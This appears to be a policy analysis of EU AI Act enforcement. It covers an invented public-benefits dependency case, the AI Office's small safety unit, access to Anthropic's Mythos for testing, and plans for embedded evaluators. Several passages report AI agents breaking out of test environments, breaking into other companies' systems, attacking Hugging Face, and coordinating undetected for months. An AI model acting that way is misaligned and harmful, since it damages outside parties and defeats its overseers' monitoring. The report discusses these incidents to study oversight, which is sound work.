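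These duties won't help soon, because they don't apply until December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 allowed until August 2030 for systems that public authorities already used before the rules applied. Once the duties apply, deployers must keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. But an authority needs logs from two years ago to see a fall over two years. A ministry could delete its logs after seven months and still meet the minimum, and nobody could then reconstruct the earlier rate.

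Until then, the panel member can ask ministries to run a re-check. Some will want to know whether their officials miss errors, and two or three re-checks would be enough to give her concrete evidence. National auditors and ombudsmen may be more useful than the AI authorities at this stage, because many can already inspect how a ministry makes decisions.

### Where the case could stop

The case could end before it reaches the panel. Most ministries might never count changed drafts, or their counts might not be comparable. The panel member might also be unable to spare months for unpaid work.

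If the re-check showed that officials now miss one error in 100, she should drop the case, or at least narrow it, because claimants would be getting better decisions than before. She could still argue that officials had lost the ability to work without the model, but the harm would then depend on whether the company later raised its prices, withdrew the model or trained it in a way the ministries disliked. This is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it is much harder to present as a concrete risk.

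Suppose instead that officials miss six errors in 100. She has to persuade a majority of the panel, including specialists in cyberattacks and computing hardware who may doubt that the matter concerns them. They could reasonably ask why the panel should accuse a model provider when the ministries set the officials' workload. She would have to answer that the provider is legally responsible for assessing risks from the model's use, and that the same thing has happened in several ministries with different workloads.

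The AI Office could close the alert within its two weeks, or delay the start of that period by asking for more evidence. If the alert concerned a flaw in a model's safeguards, the missing detail might take an afternoon to supply. Here, the office could ask for re-checks from the other ten countries. These would take most of a year and need the ministries' consent, so the office could delay the case for a long time without rejecting it.

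If the office sends its questions, the company may answer honestly that it doesn't know how officials use its drafts. That would be a complete answer, so the office couldn't fine the company for withholding information. The office would have to argue that the company should have found out, for example by asking its largest customers. This is probably the office's best argument about compliance, because it depends on what the company did rather than on a disputed theory about society.

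Before the Commission can ask for steps to reduce the risk, it needs an evaluation that gives rise to a serious concern. Ordinary tests, which measure how many drafts are wrong, would miss the problem if the model had improved while officials had become less careful. Evaluators could instead recruit former caseworkers, give half of them the model's drafts with planted errors and the other half no drafts, and compare their decisions. Researchers already use trials of this type to learn how much a model helps people with dangerous biology. The company might object that the trial tests people, while Article 92 allows only evaluations of the model. The Commission could reply that it can't otherwise investigate a risk that comes from using the model, but no court has settled the question.

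Even a successful case might change little in the ministries. The Commission could ask the company to make the model mark uncertain drafts, show which rule and which document support each conclusion, or warn public-sector customers when officials start changing fewer drafts. In nine countries, though, the software firms decide what an official sees. A ministry could also switch the warnings off because they slow people down. Officials might still change only 6% of the drafts, even though the company had done what the Commission asked.

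### Other routes

The panel member also has several ways to try to change something other than this one company's behaviour. They differ in what they can achieve and how long they take.

| Route | What it can change | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion by the scientific panel | What the AI Office and companies know; no legal duties | The panel | No deadline; probably months |
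| Revised Code of Practice | What signatories must assess | The AI Office organises the work, the Commission and the AI Board judge the result, and each company decides whether to sign | About ten months for the first Code |
| Delegated act on thresholds or Annex XIII | Which models have the extra duties | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Drafting, then three to six months for objections |
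| Yearly review under Article 112 | Proposals on high-risk uses and banned practices | The Commission assesses; changes need a further act | Every year |
| Wider review under Article 112 | Proposals on larger changes to the Act | The Commission reports to Parliament and the Council | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Amended definition of systemic risk | What providers must assess and mitigate | Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission | Eight months for the Omnibus; more than three years for the original Act |

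An opinion is the easiest option to begin. Under the European Commission regulation on the panel, members can start other panel tasks, as well as alerts, on their own initiative. The panel could use an opinion to explain how to run a blind re-check and recommend that public bodies publish change rates in a common form. It wouldn't have to accuse any company or show that the risk is specific to the best models. The regulation doesn't require a majority of all members for an opinion, although the panel's own rules may. Since the panel was still choosing its first subjects in late November 2026, an opinion looks like the best place to start. The disadvantage is that the AI Office doesn't have to answer it within two weeks, or at all.

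A revised Code could require signatories to study how far public bodies depend on their models and to share the results. This wouldn't need a new law, and the Code could specify what companies should measure in more detail than the Act can. But companies that disliked the requirement could refuse to sign, and the current Code's drafters were reluctant to put societal risks on the list that every signatory must assess in full.

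A delegated act would do little for the hypothetical case, because the model is already classified as having systemic risk. It would matter if ministries used a smaller model that isn't. The Commission may specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII, so it could perhaps replace the count of business users with a measure of how many public decisions depend on a model. A provider could challenge that measure as a new criterion rather than an update. Even if the Commission succeeded, the same risks would count as systemic, and only the set of companies required to assess them would change.

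The European Commission's *Article 112* requires the Commission to assess every year whether to amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III and the list of banned practices, and to send its findings to Parliament and the Council. Benefits are already on the high-risk list, so the review would be more useful for the council with the parking chatbot, which probably isn't covered. The Commission can add uses within the existing areas by delegated act. New areas need legislation, and the report due in August 2028 must consider whether to add any. The AI Office must develop an "objective and participative methodology" for these reviews, which should give outsiders a chance to submit evidence such as re-check results.

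Article 112, as adopted in 2024, also calls for a report on the whole Act by August 2029, with proposals for amendment where appropriate. That would be a natural time to reconsider the definition of systemic risk. By then, an official who joined a ministry in 2026 would have spent three years signing drafts.

Legislators can amend the Act without waiting for a review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the Omnibus as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The Omnibus passed quickly. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted amendments on 26 March and had agreed a final text with the Council by June. But everyone involved faced a deadline, because the high-risk rules would otherwise have started on 2 August. They would have no such deadline to agree on a broader definition. The Omnibus also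 aimed to reduce companies' burdens, whereas a definition that covered more risks would increase them. Reopening the definition could also let governments narrow it.

There is some political interest in the subject. caleaeuropeana.ro's *Parlamentul European cere reguli mai stricte pentru utilizarea inteligenței artificiale* reports that Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Members of Parliament insisted that AI must never replace human political responsibility and proposed an observatory inside Parliament to evaluate AI laws after adoption and study AI's effects on democratic processes. The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reports that the heads of the EU's governments will return to AI on 5 February 2027, and that a Social Summit planned for the same year will focus on AI's effects on societies. Neither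 the resolution nor the meetings change the definition, but someone with results from two or three ministries would have an audience for them.

### The advisers' statement of November 2026

On 16 November 2026, two of the Commission's advisory bodies published a joint statement on dependency and human agency, among other subjects. One was the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, and the other was the Commission's ethics body, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, they write that people, organisations and whole societies are becoming more dependent on AI, and that its spread through government and essential public services creates "new forms of societal and strategic dependency".

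DG Humana lists the advisers' four recommendations. The EU should keep its rules strong, let AI develop and spread only as fast as the danger allows, become able to test models without relying on the companies, and set up a system for safety and continuous learning. The advisers would let low-risk uses go ahead faster, but they want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The invented benefits system would count as difficult to reverse if stopping it really took 1,400 extra officials.

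The statement is advice, so the panel couldn't cite it as a legal basis, but it could help show that dependence is foreseeable. A harm must be actual or reasonably foreseeable to count towards systemic risk, and a company would find it harder to call dependence unforeseeable after the Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers have described it.

The advisers' remedies for dependency mostly aim to make Europe rely less on the companies and foreign actors that develop AI. They recommend more European expertise, evaluation facilities and technological sovereignty. If the 12 ministries followed this advice by moving to a European model, they would be less exposed to a foreign supplier's decisions, but their officials could go on signing 94% of the drafts unchanged.

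The advisers also want authorities to learn from near misses. In a benefits office, a near miss is a wrong draft that an official catches in time. A register of these would have shown 880,000 a year at the old rate and 240,000 now, and readers would probably have concluded that the system had become safer. Such a register needs to be read alongside the results of blind re-checks.

The call to protect human agency, people's ability to act and decide for themselves, leaves open whose agency matters. DG Humana raises this objection through its housing clerk, who can move a name on the list but can't see what the ranking left out, while the applicants can't tell her anything in a form the list can record. The objection also applies to benefits, where a rule that gave officials more time per draft would protect their judgement, but a claimant who wanted to challenge a decision would also need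 to know that a model had drafted it, which facts the model had used, and whether the person hearing the appeal could decide the claim without the model.

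## Whether the AI Office is equipped to monitor

If the scientific panel sent an alert about the benefits system, it would go to the AI Office, where about 40 people work on AI safety. They also supervise every other advanced model on the EU market. To monitor well, they need the right skills, access to the models, early news of problems, and the freedom to act and publish what they find. By early December 2026 the Office had held its full powers for only four months, and most of its record concerned AI agents that broke into other companies' computers.

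### Forty people and about ten companies

In June 2026 Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that the AI Office employed more than 140 people. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe.

Later counts are close to that. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for late July, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relies on Politico, gives 37. A New York Times article from September put the unit at about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). But AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes "an additional 38 people" joining the office. AP probably mistook the existing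 unit for new staff, because 38 additional people in July would have brought the safety unit to nearly 80 by September.

The office as a whole has grown more slowly than the Commission planned. In May 2024 the Commission announced that the office would have more than 140 staff when it started work that June, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). A year after the launch, data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office* counted just over 100 experts. Virkkunen answered Müller two years after the June 2024 date in the announcement.

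The safety unit also lacked a permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while the Commission was organising the drafting of the Code of Practice. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, filled in. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official who had worked on telecoms policy, roaming charges and technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but, as tportal notes, no direct experience of AI safety.

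His staff have more. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, written while the post was still vacant, names early recruits from the University of Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. Another vacancy that Transformer mentioned, Lead Scientific Adviser, has since gone to Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, according to the Commission statement carried by 1848.

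Whether the safety unit's 40 people are enough depends on how many companies they monitor. Virkkunen said in October that the safety questions had gone to about ten companies and the copyright questions to about 20, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The unit therefore has about four people for each company with an advanced model. Four capable people could read a company's safety framework closely and notice what was missing, but they would struggle to also test every new model, follow up incidents, write guidance and check the company's claims about its own tests. Colleagues in the regulation and compliance unit can take on some of the legal work.

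A case about human influence would also need different skills. Cybersecurity experts can work out how an agent escaped from a test environment, but the unit would need people who understand how ministries work and can run trials with human participants to find out whether benefits officials still notice wrong drafts. The blind re-check in the invented benefits case would occupy more than a sixth of the safety unit for a year, so the AI Office would depend on ministries for most of this work.

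The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act could also help. An opinion piece in European Business Review recalls Virkkunen's promise to expand that team to 200 people, five times the size of the safety unit. The Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under that law. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface argues that the Digital Services Act should be the main law for risks from how people use ChatGPT, including risks to elections. According to Uuk, she wants the two teams to connect their risk assessments. That would help with a product that millions of people use at home, but much less with a benefits system inside a ministry.

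The office's funding is harder to trace than its staffing. Euronews reported in February 2024 that the Commission had planned no additional funds for the office in the EU's 2021 to 2027 budget, so the money had to come from existing programmes. In September 2026, the New York Times still listed budget limits among the obstacles to enforcement. More money could pay for outside testers, which may be quicker than hiring officials, but the office would still need enough experts of its own to judge the quality of those tests.

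### Who could test Mythos

The EU's hardest struggle for access in 2026 was over Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic presents Mythos. |
| Late May | Anthropic offers access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. |
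| 30 June | The US government lifts an order that had barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5. |
| 2 August | The Commission gains the power to demand access to models. |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, and ENISA can test it within about a week. |
| 10 September | The Commission confirms that ENISA is testing Mythos 5. |

Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) describes ENISA as the first EU agency due to get Mythos. The AI Office wasn't part of the arrangement. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the office, so its findings can reach the people who supervise Anthropic. But ENISA joined a programme for finding and repairing software flaws. An evaluation under Article 92 would have a different purpose, such as checking whether Anthropic had assessed the model's risks properly.

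The two sides spent months on the terms. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that they had to agree on secure arrangements on the European side. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, adds that they discussed how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. Both had reason to worry, because ENISA would be showing a private American company where European software was weak, and Anthropic would be letting outsiders use a tool that criminals would want.

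The American order was a more serious obstacle because neither side could negotiate it away. Anthropic had to switch off Mythos 5 worldwide, and even its own employees outside the US couldn't use it, according to Techzine. If the US government issued a similar order now, the Commission could demand access under the AI Act while American law forbade the company to give it. The Commission might then fine the company, but a fine wouldn't give European testers access to the model.

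The Commission's new powers may have led to the agreement in September, but the Commission hasn't said whether pressure played a part, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA had the model less than six weeks after the powers began. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, had warned in the spring that the Commission would make sure of access from August "if needed". Thirty members of the European Parliament had also written to Virkkunen in May.

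Two other cases suggest that the company's willingness mattered at least as much. OpenAI gave the Commission access to an earlier model in the spring, when nobody could force it to. The UK's AI Security Institute tested the original Mythos before any EU body, although it relies on agreements with companies and can't fine them. The institute's staff concentrate on research and testing, while the AI Office also has to handle complaints and prepare legal decisions, so comparing headcounts alone would overstate the EU's capacity for research and testing.

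ENISA gained access to Mythos 5, but by September Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which neither ENISA nor the UK institute had received, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Next Web reports that nobody has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. A configuration with strict safeguards might refuse most of the requests that would show what the model can do.

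### Outside and embedded evaluators

Virkkunen said in October that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate and that testing them well took expertise and time. With a unit of 40 staff, the AI Office will have to rely heavily on tests by people who work for neither the office nor the AI company.

On 15 July 2026 the AI Office held an online workshop on who should count as a suitable outside evaluator. Experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An evaluator should know the relevant field, be able to run the tests, and be free from the AI company's managerial, financial or operational influence. In October the office published a report on the workshop, which gives its current views and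 may change. It also sent companies guidance on outside evaluation with its August requests for information.

A score would be most useful for judging testers' financial independence, because the AI companies usually choose and pay them. Suppose a small firm earns 80% of its income from one AI company. Its staff may be excellent and honest, but the firm could lose most of its income if it wrote a harsh report. Under a scoring system, the firm could receive a lower score for this even if it had the best technical record. But if the office set the standard too high, few firms would qualify, since only a few AI companies buy this kind of work.

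The office is now considering a more ambitious approach, embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside an AI company for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop on the subject in January 2027. The questions include whether evaluators should see training data, incident records, logs and models that the company uses only internally. The office also asks how long evaluators should stay and who should settle disputes about what they may examine.

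A long stay has obvious advantages over a two-week test. An evaluator could compare this month's incident records with last spring's, or ask an engineer why a safeguard had disappeared. She could also study how the AI company's own staff depend on AI. Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, whose article Uuk summarises, mentions Anthropic's report that it has handed a growing share of its development work to AI. An evaluator on site could check whether the researchers still understood that work or had begun to approve it without reading it.

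An evaluator might also come to like the company hosting her, or want a job there. The Commission therefore asks about rotating evaluators and imposing cooling-off periods, presumably before they can move to the company. So far, the office has asked questions and set a date for a workshop, but it does not yet have a programme with evaluators in place.

### How early the office hears of trouble

In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said the EU already had a legal framework for incidents like those of the summer. ECO's *Bruxelas quer controlar riscos da IA sem perder terreno* (2026) also reports that she was confident the AI Act could keep up with AI agents, which hardly existed in their modern form when the EU drafted the law. Less than four weeks later, she admitted in Lisbon that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

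Both statements can be true, since a duty to report doesn't guarantee that a company knows what has happened. The Commission also did fairly well in July, when OpenAI and Anthropic told it about their most serious incidents before telling the public. But according to Bloomberg, OpenAI later revealed that its agents had been coordinating on undetected message boards for months before they attacked Hugging Face. A deadline of a few days for reporting an incident does little good if the company takes months to notice it.

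Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic found three break-ins only when it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs after the Hugging Face attack. That is about one in every 47,000 runs. Four officials could not have found them by reading the records, even with full access. They could, however, require the company to explain why its own monitoring had missed them, which is a better use of a small staff.

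The dispute over whether the Act covers testing also affects reporting. Hardwareluxx cites a Commission representative's view that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. A company that disagreed could treat its reports as voluntary.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, is harsher. He told a Politico podcast that the Commission's working methods don't suit such fast developments and that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. The dates partly support him. The attack on Hugging Face began during a test on 9 July, and the Commission sent OpenAI its detailed questions about such incidents on 6 November, almost four months later. The Commission had no power to compel an answer for the first three and a half weeks, but it did for the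 remaining three months.

Besides information from companies, the office has a whistleblower tool and now compiles its own overview of the field. Uuk reports that on 16 November the office presented the Advisory Forum with a survey of model capabilities, recent incidents and the automation of AI research. The AI Board heard a similar presentation two days later. Regular surveys like these could show a trend that no single incident report contains, but only if someone decides to include it. A section on how many public bodies rely on each model would be easy to add.

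### Industrial policy and outside pressure

The AI Office can't be independent of the Commission's industrial policy because it carries out part of that policy. Of its six units, one deals with regulation and compliance and one with AI safety. The other four work on robotics, innovation, health and "AI for societal good". According to data.europa.eu, the Commission launched the office to support the people building Europe's AI. Even Abate's job covers model innovation and adoption as well as testing.

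If the Commission's investment plans succeed, the AI Office may have to investigate a model whose maker the Commission helped to finance. The Commission is preparing a €5 billion fund for promising European companies and working with the European Investment Bank and member states on a way to invest public money in companies' shares. Virkkunen has described faster development of Europe's own foundation models as the most important task. She told the Dublin conference that safety and innovation were equally important and reinforced each other.

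The conflict is sharpest over the gradual loss of human influence. In the same speech, Virkkunen urged companies and public administrations to rethink their processes and services around what AI can do. The Commission's strategy for spreading AI through industry and the public sector has led to funding calls worth up to €1 billion, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*. Nobody in the Commission would have reason to object if the office warned that a model could help attackers shut down hospitals, but if it warned that ministries had handed over too much work to AI, it would be criticising something its own superiors had encouraged.

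The Commission replies that people won't adopt technology they don't trust. This has some force, since a scandal over wrongly refused benefits would set back the use of AI in government for years. Calea Europeană's *Von der Leyen* (2026) reports that von der Leyen also said on 3 December that control must stay in people's hands, in a speech that promised to put AI to work in every region and sector. The argument about trust works best for harms the public can see, but people may still have a good deal of trust in a ministry whose officials have quietly stopped checking drafts.

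Foreign governments and companies also put pressure on the Commission. *Uniunea Europeana incepe investitia masiva in inteligenta artificiala*, a Romanian report from February 2025, mentions Donald Trump's threat to retaliate against the EU for fining American technology companies, and quotes Virkkunen as wanting to "help and support" companies when applying the AI rules. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her colleagues still hadn't decided in September 2026 whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the possible economic and geopolitical drawbacks.

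Companies disagree about oversight. The Straits Times' *AI worms, ‘major’ incident fears spur safety calls at industry summit* reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, warned at the Dublin conference that reviews of models mustn't slow the company down too much. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for new safety laws and mandatory incident reports. MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* describes a campaign by leading developers for industry-led safety standards. Such standards would draw on the people who know the models best, but they would also let companies help decide what the AI Office could later fault them for.

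The pressure has probably affected the law more than its enforcement. When the Commission was considering a delay to the high-risk rules in November 2025, Virkkunen explained that the technical standards weren't ready and companies needed legal certainty, according to EFE's *Bruselas destaca que "gran parte" de la ley de IA*. The standards were late, but the Commission also presented the Omnibus as a way to cut companies' costs, and the New York Times attributes the Act's slow implementation to fears about competitiveness.

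By contrast, the rules for advanced models started on time. The Commission sent binding requests to both Chinese and American companies, according to dpa (2026). AP also reported that the Commission fined large technology companies billions of euros under other EU laws in the week before the office's new powers began. Trump's threats had therefore not stopped it from fining American companies.

Still, a request for information carries little political risk for the Commission. A fine of several hundred million euros on OpenAI, or a demand that Anthropic withdraw a model, could provoke a trade dispute. The Commission itself would make that decision, and the experts who had tested the model could only recommend it. A separate agency would be less exposed to such political concerns, but legislators would have to create it and recruiting staff would take years. In the meantime, it would help if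 outsiders could compare the office's findings with what the Commission did.

### What the public gets to see

The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but does not require it to publish requests for information, companies' answers, incident reports or evaluation results. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, source code, ongoing investigations and public security, among other things.

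The Commission has so far been cautious even about naming companies. According to dpa, it identified no recipient of its August requests until Virkkunen named two in an October interview. It has a fair reason for caution, since people may assume a named company is under suspicion when it has only failed to publish a summary of its training data. That reason was weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already described their incidents publicly.

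The office publishes guidelines, meeting notices and reports such as the one on outside evaluators. These describe how it intends to supervise companies but not what it has found at any of them. It also keeps complaints and tips from whistleblowers confidential, which is necessary if engineers are to report their own employers.

A yearly report could give the public much more information without exposing anyone's secrets. It could include the number of serious incidents companies reported, how long they took to notice them, how many the office learned about from the press, and how many models the office tested. If the report showed 30 incidents and two evaluations, Parliament would have a good argument for a larger budget. The Commission could publish it without naming any company or waiting for a change in the law.

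Embedded evaluators might eventually publish more detailed findings. In its call for the January workshop, the Commission asks whether they should be free to report what access a company refused. It also asks on what grounds and for how long a company could delay publication, and how a report should mark removed passages. One suggestion is that the report should indicate whether the missing material affects its conclusions, so that readers would at least know whether a reassuring report had left out something important.
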